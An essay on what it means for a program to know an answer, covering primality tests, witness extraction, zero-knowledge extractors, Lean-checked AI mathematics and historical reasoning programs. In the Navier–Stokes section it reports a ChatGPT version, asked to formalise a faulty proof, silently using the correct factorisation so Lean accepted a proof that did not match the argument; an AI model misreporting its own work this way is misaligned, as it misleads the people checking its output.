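The testing program proves that 1591 is not prime without finding a factor, so a one-word answer can have a proof behind it. Whether anyone else can get that proof, or something else that establishes the answer, depends on the kind of question and often on whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

### A proof without a factor

Suppose the testing program runs the strong base-2 test, a refinement of the check that uses Fermat's theorem. It subtracts 1 from the number and halves the result until it gets an odd number. For 1591 this takes one halving, from 1590 to 795. The program then computes the remainder that 2 to the power 795 leaves on division by 1591. It never writes out that power, which has 240 digits. It squares repeatedly, doubles where necessary and keeps only the remainders:

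2, 8, 64, 914, 121, 644, 561, 1294, 1408, 156

These are the remainders for 2 to the powers 1, 3, 6, 12, 24, 49, 99, 198, 397 and 795. If 1591 were prime, the last one would be 1 or 1590. It is 156, so the program prints "no".

To see why, suppose 1591 is prime, and let x be the last remainder, the one left by 2 to the power 795. By Fermat's theorem, 2 to the power 1590 leaves a remainder of 1. That power is the square of 2 to the power 795, so 1591 divides x² − 1, which equals (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so 1591 divides x − 1 or x + 1, and x can only be 1 or 1590. But x is 156, so 1591 isn't prime, although the proof doesn't identify the numbers that divide it.

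Sometimes the same test also reveals a factor. The program finds that 2 to the power 85 leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 341, and that the square of 32 leaves a remainder of 1. So 341 divides 32² − 1, which is 31 × 33, but it divides neither 31 nor 33. It must therefore share a factor with each of them, and 341 is 31 × 11. For 1591, the square of 156 leaves a remainder of 471 instead of 1, so the program can't find a factor this way.

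The steps that lead to a "yes" prove less. For 1597, which is prime, dividing 2 to the power 399 by 1597 leaves a remainder of 610, and dividing 610 squared by 1597 leaves 1596. That is one of the patterns the test accepts, but the test also accepts 2047, which is 23 × 89. Since 2047 is the smallest composite number that passes, the test correctly decides every odd number from 3 to 2045. We can trust a "yes" in that range only because somebody has checked that no smaller composite passes, and the trace for 1597 doesn't include that check.

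A person might instead notice that 1591 is 9 short of 1600 and write it as 40² − 3², which factors into (40 − 3)(40 + 3), or 37 × 43. This method is quick here because the factors are close together. For 2047, it requires trying eleven squares, from 46² to 56², before finding one that exceeds 2047 by a perfect square.

Both arguments are valid and reach the same verdict, but a reader who doesn't know Fermat's theorem would learn nothing from the ten remainders.

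### Confirming a product and knowing the factors

The number 1591 comes from the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Aaronson quotes. Most people could confirm with a little effort that 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer could quickly name the prime factors of 1591. Yet Stalnaker points out that the answers to the two questions have the same content. This makes it unclear whether someone who can answer only the first question knows the factors. He thinks it doesn't help to say that she knows them when asked one way but not another, because we also want to say what people know when nobody is asking.

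This case is awkward for any account of knowledge, such as the one used in distributed systems, in which knowing some facts means knowing everything that follows from them.

Aaronson replies that we should consider infinite families of questions rather than one question at a time. "Is 1591 = 43 × 37?" belongs to a family about products, and "What are the prime factors of 1591?" belongs to a family about factors. On his proposal, knowing the answer means having an efficient method for the whole family. School multiplication takes about n² steps for two numbers of n digits. The fastest known way to factor an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n, which soon becomes impractical as n grows. So someone can have an efficient method for products without having one for factors, which resolves Stalnaker's puzzle.

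A person who can compute some functions efficiently, and can keep combining them, does not thereby become omniscient. Aaronson supports this with a result that Alan Cobham published in 1965. Cobham started with a few functions, including addition and multiplication, and gave rules for building new ones, among them a restricted form of repetition. These rules generate exactly the functions that a computer can calculate efficiently. They don't generate exponentiation, because just writing down its result can take exponentially many digits. As far as anyone knows, they don't generate factoring either.

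Aaronson uses the same idea to explain what mathematicians mean by a "known" prime. In 2011 the largest was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, whose digits would fill about 30,000 pages. Nobody would say that we also knew "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1", even though the phrase picks out exactly one number. Anyone could write a program guaranteed to find that number, because there is always a prime between a number and its double, but having a program that would eventually print the right answer is not the same as knowing the answer. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for printing the digits of 2ᵏ − 1, and no method that is provably as fast for printing the next prime.

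His proposal works well for mathematical skills, but a single question belongs to many families, the difficulty that Conee and Feldman raised for reliabilism. The person who saw that 1591 is 40² − 3² has an efficient method for numbers whose factors lie close together, but not for numbers in general, so whether she counts as knowing the factors of 1591 depends on which family we choose. A reader of this report also knows that 1591 is 37 × 43, simply from having read it. Aaronson claims only that knowledge of individual statements is a small part of what we mean by "knowledge". He may be right, but it is the part at issue when someone asks whether a program knows that 1591 isn't prime.

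### Getting a witness out of yes/no answers

A program that prints only one word can still help someone find a witness, if that person may choose the questions. The standard example is satisfiability. A logical formula is satisfiable if there is some way to set its variables to true or false that makes the whole formula true. Take this one:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Suppose a decider prints "yes" or "no" for any formula of this kind. Four calls are enough to find a solution:

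| Question put to the decider | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula satisfiable? | yes | there is a solution |
| Is it still satisfiable with x true? | yes | keep x true |
| And with x true and y true? | no | y must be false |
| And with x true, y false and z true? | yes | z can be true |

The witness is x = true, y = false, z = true, and anyone can check it against the three brackets without trusting the decider. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 calls to the decider, so the search is fast if the decider is fast.

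This table reads much like the notes of someone solving a Sudoku, who tries a value, finds a contradiction and crosses the value out. A yes/no procedure can therefore produce a trace that resembles human reasoning. But the steps in the trace are those of whoever chose the questions. The four lines would be identical whether the decider tested every combination or looked the answers up in a table.

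The same trick finds factors if a program can answer questions like "Does 1591 have a factor between 2 and k?" The answer is "no" for k = 20, 30 and 35, "yes" for 37, and "no" for 36, so 37 is a factor. The testing program can't answer these questions because it only decides whether a number is prime. Factoring would be easy if running a fast primality test on a few well-chosen numbers were enough to factor any number, but nobody has found a way to do that.

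In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson quotes, Kurt Gödel considered a machine that decides whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this by trying every string of up to n symbols, but for n = 1,000 that would take longer than the universe will last. If a machine could do it in about n or n² steps, Gödel wrote, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Someone with such a machine could also extract the whole proof by asking whether there is a proof that begins with a given symbol, then with a given pair of symbols, and so on.

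Gödel's question has become the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve efficiently. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check efficiently, even if the witness is hard to find. Nearly all researchers expect the classes to differ, but nobody has an accepted proof.

### Why "no" is harder to back up

If the decider wrongly prints "yes" for a formula with no solution, the calls end in values that fail the check, which exposes the mistake. The check can't catch a wrong "no" at the first call, because that answer produces no values to check.

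To back up a "no", someone needs a refutation, which is a proof that no solution exists. Some are short. Take the formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y)

The first two brackets force x to be true, since y can't be both true and false. The last two force x to be false for the same reason. This contradiction rules out all four combinations of values without listing them.

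Nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a reasonably short refutation, and most researchers doubt it. Aaronson gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. A person sees this at once by counting. Given the principle as a logical formula for 1,000 holes, standard satisfiability programs try one arrangement of pigeons after another. Researchers have proved that large classes of such methods need exponentially many steps, so the shortest proof a program can write in its own format may be exponentially longer than the one a person would give.

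The best-known example of an enormous machine proof shows how much longer the evidence for a no can be than the evidence for a yes. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. For the numbers from 1 to 7,824 this is possible, and the witness is a list of 7,824 colours. For the numbers from 1 to 7,825 it is impossible, and the computer's proof took up about 200 terabytes. Another program can check the proof, but it is too long for a person to read.

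According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the assumption that every method for deciding satisfiability takes exponential time on the hardest formulas. OpenAI released the output for specialists to examine. If the disproof holds, faster deciders exist. The longest refutations could then also be shorter than people thought, because the full trace of a provably correct decider is itself a refutation. They might still be far too long to count as short, and P versus NP would remain open.

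### Programs that print their evidence

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every answer, so the witness doesn't have to be extracted afterwards. Suppose a program must decide whether a group of people can be split into two teams with no enemies on the same team. If the answer is "yes", it prints the two teams. If the answer is "no", it prints a ring of people, each an enemy of the next, with an odd number of members. Neighbors in the ring would have to be on opposite teams, which is impossible when the number is odd. A separate checker, usually much simpler than the program, confirms either kind of witness.

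Primality also has short witnesses for both answers. For 1591 the witness can be the factors 37 and 43, or just the number 2, since anyone can repeat the strong test with it. For 1597 the program can use a method that Vaughan Pratt published in 1975, and print the number 11 together with the factorisation 1596 = 2² × 3 × 7 × 19. The checker confirms that 11 to the power 1596 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 1597. It then divides 1596 by each of its prime factors, which gives 798, 532, 228 and 84, and confirms that 11 to each of these powers leaves a remainder other than 1 (the remainders are 1596, 222, 1150 and 1183). The powers of 11 therefore run through 1,596 different remainders before they repeat. If 1597 were composite, fewer would be available, because remainders that share a factor with it could never appear. For larger numbers, the printout must also include witnesses that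 the listed factors are prime.

With this witness, a user can trust "yes" for 1597 without relying on anyone's survey of the numbers below 2047. Even if the program is full of bugs, a sound checker will reject any wrong answer. Hao Wang's theorem prover printed complete proofs in the late 1950s, and the annual competition for satisfiability programs now requires refutations that a separate program can check.

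A certifying program prints a witness that can be used to check its answer. This makes it more plausible to say that the program has a reason for its answer than if it printed only a single word. But the witness still doesn't show what the answer was based on, because the program may have found the witness only after reaching the answer.

### What an extractor can get out of a machine

Cryptographers need to know whether a machine has a piece of information even when the machine must not reveal it. For example, a bank may want evidence that a customer's device holds a secret key without seeing the key. Cryptographers have therefore developed an exact definition of what it means for a machine to know something.

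Lindell's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge* starts with the example of the shortest path from A to B. Such a path certainly exists, but that doesn't show that you know it. Cryptographic keys raise the same problem. In many systems the public key is h = gˣ, calculated using remainders, where g is a fixed number and x is the secret. Every possible h has some x, so a machine that is asked whether h has a secret exponent can always truthfully print "yes", and its answer is no evidence that it knows the exponent.

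Lindell first says that a machine knows something if it can output it, as a student knows the material if she can give the answers in the test. The difficulty is to say what "can" means. It is not enough that some program prints the secret, because for every secret there is a program that prints it. Nor is it enough that a second program, an extractor, prints the secret while it has access to the machine, because the extractor might contain the secret already. So the definition requires one extractor that works for every statement and every machine. Call the machine the prover, and call the program that tests it the verifier. In slightly simplified form:

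A test has knowledge error κ if an efficient extractor can run any prover that passes with probability ε > κ and output the secret with probability at least ε − κ.

The knowledge error allows for provers that pass by luck. The extractor may stop the prover, return it to an earlier state and run it again with a different input.

Claus Schnorr's protocol, from the end of the 1980s, shows how this works. Real systems use enormous numbers, but this example uses small ones. The remainders of the powers of 2 on division by 23 repeat every eleven steps, so calculations with the exponents are done modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder on division by 11. The prover's secret is 7, and its public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

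1. The prover picks a random number, called a nonce, and keeps it to itself. Say it is 3. The prover sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10.
3. The prover replies with 3 + 7c, modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2 to the power of the reply leaves the same remainder as 8 × 13ᶜ.

If the challenge is 2, the reply is 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The verifier finds that 2⁶ leaves 18 and so does 8 × 13², and accepts. The extractor now returns the prover to the moment just after it sent 8 and gives it the challenge 5 instead. The reply is 38, which is 5 modulo 11. Writing r for the nonce and s for the secret, the extractor has two equations modulo 11:

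r + 2s = 6

r + 5s = 5

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3s = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The only solution is s = 7, since 3 × 7 = 21, which is also 10 modulo 11. The extractor has computed the secret although the prover never sent it.

An ordinary verifier can't do what the extractor does, because it sees only one reply for each nonce. But when a device reuses a nonce, outsiders can. Sony signed PlayStation 3 software using a related scheme, with the same nonce in every signature, and in 2010 hackers used this to recover the signing key.

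A prover without the secret can guess the challenge in advance and prepare a first message to suit it. It then passes one time in eleven, so the knowledge error is 1/11. Repeating the test reduces the error quickly, and a cheating prover would pass ten rounds about once in 26 billion attempts. But with only eleven possible secrets, the extractor could try them all and ignore the prover. The definition is informative only when the secret is too hard to find without the prover's help.

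This criterion depends on how the machine would reply to challenges that nobody has sent. A machine that plays back the recording "8, then 6" replies correctly to the challenge 2, but it doesn't know the secret, because it has no reply to the challenge 5. The machine's trace doesn't matter, because the extractor never looks inside the machine. A table that stores all eleven replies for the nonce 3 would therefore count as knowing 7, just as much as a program that does the multiplication, because the extractor gets 7 from either. McDermott would be happy with this verdict, but Block would not.

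The four questions about the logical formula also amount to an extractor. If we extend the definition from provers to deciders, a fast and reliable satisfiability decider knows a solution to every satisfiable formula, although it prints only "yes". By the same standard, the testing program doesn't know the factors of a large number that it correctly calls composite, or at least nobody has an extractor that would get them out of it. Stalnaker's person who can only confirm products doesn't know the factors of a two-hundred-digit number either, because the extractor would have to ask her about impossibly many pairs. These verdicts are sensible, but they concern possession of data. The definition doesn't involve belief or reasons, and a cryptographer can use it without any view on whether the prover believes that 7 is the secret.

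### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Cryptographers show this by writing a simulator, a program without the secret that produces records just like those of real exchanges. This is easy for Schnorr's protocol with a randomly chosen challenge, because the simulator can work backwards. It picks the challenge 2 and the reply 6, then calculates the first message that fits them, which is 8. The record, "8, 2, 6", is identical to the genuine one, although the simulator didn't use the secret, 7.

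The verifier has good evidence because it chose the challenge after it received the 8. A third party who reads only the three numbers can't tell whether they came in that order, so even a correct trace gives them no evidence that its producer knew anything.

Lindell describes zero knowledge as protection against a cheating verifier and the extractor requirement as protection against a cheating prover. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a machine that sends only "yes" when asked whether a public key has a secret exponent reveals nothing, but it also gives no evidence of what it knows.

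The combination works for every problem in NP, given a secure way to commit to hidden information. Lindell demonstrates it with a network of towns and a round trip that visits each town once. The prover shuffles the names of the towns, draws the resulting map and covers it up. The verifier then asks the prover either to uncover the whole map and explain the shuffling, which shows that the map is genuine, or to uncover only the roads on the round trip, which shows that the trip exists. Either response alone reveals nothing about the route through the real towns, but an extractor that rewinds the prover and gets both responses can work out the route. A prover who doesn't know a route can prepare for only one of the two requests, so they have less than one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds.

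Because finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP, someone could show in this way that they have a proof of a theorem without revealing any of it. The verifier would have excellent reason to believe the theorem but would not learn why it is true.

### Whether a machine can know that it is right

In all these cases, someone other than the machine does the checking. To have Sosa's reflective knowledge, or to meet BonJour's objection to the clairvoyant, the machine would need some grasp of its own reliability. Logicians have studied a version of this requirement by adding a symbol for "it is known that" to the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. Here "known" means provable in an intuitive sense, and a knowing machine is one that generates everything it knows by a fixed program. *Theory of Knowing Machines* surveys this work and extends proofs that such a machine can know its own code exactly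 but can't also know that it is correct, even if it is.

The reason is close to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a machine knew both its exact code and that everything it knows is true. From its code it could construct a sentence G, which states that this machine never comes to know G. If the machine did come to know G, then G would be true, so the machine would not know it, which is a contradiction. So the machine never comes to know G. But the machine can go through this argument itself, because the argument uses only its code and its correctness, and it knows both. It would then know that it never comes to know G, which is what G states, so it would know G after all. The machine therefore can't have known both its code and its correctness. *Theory of Knowing Machines* also defines a machine that, in at least one case, does know its own code and that it is sound, so the limit has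 exceptions.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that people are not machines, because human mathematicians can see that their own rules are consistent and no machine can do this. Aaronson finds their argument unconvincing. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was about his own system, and the theorem no longer applies to a computer that is allowed to make occasional mistakes, as people are. Requiring a program to prove its own soundness before it can know anything probably sets a standard that people don't meet.

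The theorem also doesn't apply to simple programs, only to machines that reason about arithmetic in general, including about themselves. For example, the strong base-2 test gives the right answer for every odd number from 3 to 2046, and a computer can quickly confirm this by checking them all.

### The 722 manuscripts

Outside checking became urgent in practice in 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October by a model it hadn't released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. For the other 362, mathematicians have the finished arguments but no account of how the model found them.

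Many of the results have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, whether the model found the proof by insight, by blind search or by copying it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, whereas *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counts 127 solved problems, about a third of 372. The two figures may measure different things.

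The results without a Lean proof depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are a small fraction of the 722, but they reflect only the errors caught within days. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable but thinks that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the proofs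 that Lean hasn't checked.

One gap that even a Lean proof leaves is between the formal theorem and the problem mathematicians cared about, since a mistranslated statement can still have a correct proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

The other gap is between the Lean proof and the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate it with a school exercise in showing that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and told a version of ChatGPT to put the argument into Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof was sound, but the argument it supposedly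 translated was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes both a written proof and a Lean version. One estimate in the written proof bounds certain derivatives of a function by using four more derivatives than the result has. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so Lean checked a weaker claim. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is right, but they do not say the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

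Mathematicians can therefore know from the Lean check that a theorem is true without understanding why. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop". Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

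## Programs whose steps have been compared with human reasoning

A program and a person can reach the same answer in different ways, so researchers have also compared their steps. This first became possible in 1956, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. An early report on it, *The Logic Theory Machine*, describes its methods as similar to those observed in people solving problems. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) says that Newell and Simon studied how they themselves proved theorems and built what they found into the program.

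### The Logic Theorist and Wang's programs

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would turn into the statement after a change of letters. If it found none, it looked for a theorem of the form "if A, then B" whose second half matched the statement, and then tried to prove A. Methods like these are heuristics, or rules of thumb, which often find a proof quickly but don't guarantee one.

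Newell, Shaw and Simon tried the program on the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the same kind of theorem that used a decision procedure instead. Wang's *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) compares the results:

| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
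|---|---|---|
| The 52 theorems | proved 38 | proved all, in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | failed after 23 minutes | about 6 seconds |

Wang's program spent most of its five minutes reading punched cards and printing, and less than half a minute proving theorems. The two programs ran on different computers, so the times aren't strictly comparable. But speed doesn't explain all 14 of the Logic Theorist's failures, because its designers knew that one of those theorems was impossible for it to prove.

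Theorem 2.45 says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Wang's program proves it like this, with the symbols put into words:

| Line | What the program did |
|---|---|
| not (P or Q) → not P | started with the theorem |
| → not P, P or Q | moved "P or Q" across the arrow and dropped its "not" |
| P → P or Q | did the same with "not P" |
| P → P, Q | replaced "or" with a comma |

A line is true if at least one thing to the right of the arrow is true whenever everything to the left is true. Once only letters remain, the program checks whether the same letter appears on both sides. P does, so the program prints "VALID" and "QED".

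These lines record the program's search from top to bottom, and they form a proof when read from bottom to top, because the last line is obvious and each of the others follows from the one below it. So the execution trace of a decision procedure can be a valid argument that a person can follow. When a statement isn't a theorem, the search also shows why. If we change "or" to "and" in theorem 2.45, one branch of the search ends in P → Q. This fails when P is true and Q is false, the only case in which the altered statement is false.

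For theorem 2.45, a person would say that if neither P nor Q is true, then in particular P isn't. The Logic Theorist's proof is closer to this than the proof by Wang's program. The Logic Theorist starts from an earlier theorem, "if P, then P or Q", and applies another, that "if A, then B" implies "if not B, then not A". Wang's program uses no earlier theorems and always works on the leftmost connective, whether or not that is the interesting one.

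The difference is far greater for one of Wang's longer examples, which contains "if and only if" thirteen times. Each occurrence splits the search in two, so the complete proof has about 16,000 lines, and Wang estimated that it would take five hours to print. But a formula built only from letters and "if and only if" is true in every case exactly when each letter occurs an even number of times. In Wang's formula, P occurs four times, Q six times and R four times, so anyone who knows this rule can confirm by counting that the formula is true in every case.

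Wang thought his results revealed a "fundamental inadequacy" in the heuristic approach. The Logic Theorist's designers had defended heuristics by pointing out that a systematic search through all possible proofs would take thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient algorithm. Martin Davis, in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, thinks that the designers invited this criticism, but that Wang had overlooked their aim. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) gives that aim as learning how it is possible to solve difficult problems, and a faster program that works in an unhuman way doesn't help with that. It does show that a program can be right and print a valid proof every time without resembling a person.

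Wang did notice one amusing resemblance to human reasoning. A later program of his would print several lines of a proof quickly, then stop for a while "as if it were thinking hard". In one case it printed fifteen lines, paused for more than two minutes while it searched for the substitution that would complete the proof, and then printed the rest.

### A student and the General Problem Solver

In 1961 Newell and Simon published a much closer comparison, in *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought*. They gave a student twelve rules for rewriting logical expressions and asked him to think aloud while he tried to turn

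(if R, then not P) and (if not R, then Q)

into

not (not Q and P)

They then compared a transcript of what he said with the trace of their General Problem Solver (GPS) working on the same problem. GPS compares the expression it has with the one it wants, picks a difference between them, and looks for a rule that reduces it. If the rule doesn't fit the expression, GPS first tries to change the expression so that the rule fits.

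The two records agree at several points where they might easily have differed. Both the student and the program considered keeping only one half of the expression, and both gave that up because it would lose a letter that the target needed. Both then rewrote "if … then" as "or", hoping to use a rule that merges two halves with a term in common. This gave them

(not R or not P) and (R or Q)

but the merging rule didn't apply, because one half contained "not R" and the other "R".

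GPS then applied the rewriting rule to the second half again, which undid its previous step. The student instead said that he should have used the rule on the left half only, and went back to correct his earlier move. Both arrived at the same expression, but only the student had recognised a mistake. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in their program corresponded to this. Someone comparing only the expressions, without the student's remarks, would have missed the difference.

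The comparison covered one student and one problem. Some agreement was to be expected, because Newell and Simon had developed GPS with the help of transcripts like his. But GPS couldn't have picked up the student's way of talking from examples, because it didn't learn from text. Its trace was a log of its own operations, so where the trace matched the transcript, the program had done what the student said he was doing.

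The student may not have been doing what he said he was. Many psychologists distrusted introspection, and from 1980 Anders Ericsson and Simon set out conditions under which reports like his could count as evidence. They argued that people can reliably report what they are attending to at the moment if they are asked only to say what is going through their minds. Putting a mental image into words may slow them down, but it shouldn't change the order of their thoughts. Asking them to explain themselves is riskier, because they have to think about things they would otherwise have ignored. Reports made some time afterwards are riskier still. People also can't report processes that never reach their attention, such as how they recognise a face.

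In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud made no detectable difference to how well people performed, although it often made them slower. People did better when they were asked for explanations, which suggests that explaining changed how they approached the task.

These conditions matter for language models because most worked solutions in books and on websites are explanations for a reader, which Ericsson and Simon would not have accepted as records of thought. Language models learn to write solutions from this kind of text. They also use the steps they write in their computation, whereas the student could have worked in silence.

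### Expert systems that answered "why"

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying several hundred rules supplied by medical experts. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, explained what MYCIN was doing. *Explanation* (1980) describes how it worked.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as deciding which organisms a treatment should cover, to the rules that could achieve it and the facts those rules needed. In one consultation, it asks whether a significant number of organisms grew in a patient's sample. The doctor types "why", and TEIRESIAS displays the rule that needs this fact. According to the rule, if the sample was collected by a sterile method, the organism was present in significant numbers, and the site isn't normally sterile, there is strong evidence of a disease that needs treating. A second "why"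 displays the rule that uses this conclusion to locate the infection, and a third displays the rule that uses the location to choose which organisms to treat. Typing "how" starts from a goal and lists the rules MYCIN has already used for it, the one it is using now and those it has yet to try.

TEIRESIAS could explain MYCIN's reasoning because MYCIN kept a log of every rule it tried. The designers put accuracy first and describe having to resist the temptation to "dress things up just a bit". The explanations were therefore faithful, at least about which rules MYCIN had tried.

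*Explanation* acknowledges that the usefulness of an explanation depends heavily on its level of detail. A player would learn nothing from a chess program that explained a move by saying that it "picked the best choice", or by listing processor operations. Some programs may have no suitable level. A program that diagnosed diseases by calculating probabilities might be very effective, but its designers could not turn the calculation into anything that a doctor unfamiliar with the mathematics would recognise as reasoning. MYCIN's rules were easier to follow because doctors had written them as descriptions of their own practice.

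William Clancey found out what these explanations lacked when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently, but MYCIN contained nothing about teeth. A student who typed "why" could see the rule and the goal it served, but not the medical reason for the rule.

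Another rule checks that a patient is over 17 before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic, so that MYCIN won't ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. A student reading the rule might wrongly conclude that age matters medically here. According to a footnote in *Explanation*, the designers had arranged the conditions in some rules to control the order in which MYCIN looked for facts, and the system had no record of which rules these were.

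The traces are still faithful despite Clancey's criticism. MYCIN ruled out tetracycline because the patient was under eight. Adding a paragraph about teeth would have made the explanation more useful to a student, but it would no longer have been an accurate account of how MYCIN reached its advice. The reason for the rule came from the doctors who wrote it, much as the reason the testing program's method works came from the mathematicians who proved it.

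A busy doctor may have forgotten the reason too, and still know that young children shouldn't have tetracycline. But a doctor who knows that the rule protects children's teeth can see that it should be broken when a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection that no other available drug will treat. MYCIN could break it only if somebody had already written an exception.

### Proofs written to look human

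After Wang, research on theorem proving moved further from human methods. Ganesalingam and Gowers describe the turning point as John Alan Robinson's resolution, a single rule of inference that was much more effective than earlier methods but produced proofs that people found hard or impossible to follow. In 1996 a program called EQP took eight days of computing to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for six decades.

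A minority of researchers continued to study how people prove theorems. In the 1970s Woody Bledsoe gave up on resolution because it did poorly on problems that people found easy, and he had more success with programs that used mathematicians' techniques. Raymond Reiter's program copied another human habit, checking that a statement is plausible before trying to prove it. The program abandoned any goal that was false in a simple example.

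Ganesalingam and Gowers discuss how Reiter's program handled an exercise about a set S of elements of a group. The task is to show that S contains the inverse of each of its elements, given that whenever x and y are in S, so is x times the inverse of y. The program took an element b of S and looked for an x and a y that would produce the inverse of b. It had only b to work with, so it tried b for both. This gives the identity element, which is not generally the inverse of b. A mathematician who tried this would probably notice that it puts the identity in S, and that using the identity for x and b for y finishes the proof. So a program can share a general strategy with people and still approach a particular problem in a way they find odd.

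The program that Ganesalingam and Gowers wrote solves elementary problems in mathematics and writes up its solutions in ordinary mathematical English. One problem concerns a function f that never gives the same output for two different inputs. The task is to show that if x is the output for some input in A and for some input in B, then it is the output for an input that is in both. The program calls the two inputs y and z and states that they must be equal. It then writes that "We would like to find" an element of both sets that f sends to x, and chooses y. The logic doesn't need that statement of the goal, but it shows the reader where the proof is going, and Wang's print-outs contain nothing like it.

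To test how convincing the writing was, they ran an experiment on Gowers's blog in 2013. An undergraduate and a doctoral student each wrote proofs for five problems that the program had solved. Gowers published the three proofs of each problem side by side and later revealed that one of them was by a computer. Several hundred readers then voted on which one it was. On a typical problem, about half of them picked the program's proof, compared with the third expected from guessing, and only about half of those who were right said they were confident. These figures are rough, because the voters were volunteers who could read one another's comments, but they show that many mathematically educated readers couldn't tell the difference even when they were looking for it.

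Ganesalingam and Gowers claim that their program could not write like this "if it did not mirror very closely the way that human mathematicians think". They may be right about their own program, which they designed to work that way. But the votes don't support the claim, because the readers saw only the finished proofs. Someone could attach a writing program to a decision procedure and have it compose a readable proof after the search had finished. Ganesalingam and Gowers also complain that mathematicians tend to write in a way that conceals how they found their ideas, so by their account, passing for a human author is poor evidence that a program thinks like one.

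### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Newell and Simon, Ganesalingam and Gowers, and MYCIN's designers all set out to make their programs' steps resemble human ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model without specifying what its steps should look like. Its researchers gave many problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, to a language model that had been trained only to predict text. An automatic checker rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between separate pairs of markers, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. The training strengthened whatever had led to reward.

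The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Its traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back over its own work. In the best-known example, it stopped partway through an algebra calculation and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. According to DeepSeek, the word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became common later.

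The checker reported only whether an answer was right and in the required format, and a model trained on those reports wrote pages that look like someone thinking. This is close to a yes/no procedure producing a trace that resembles human reasoning, but the checker could only select among things the model already had some tendency to write.

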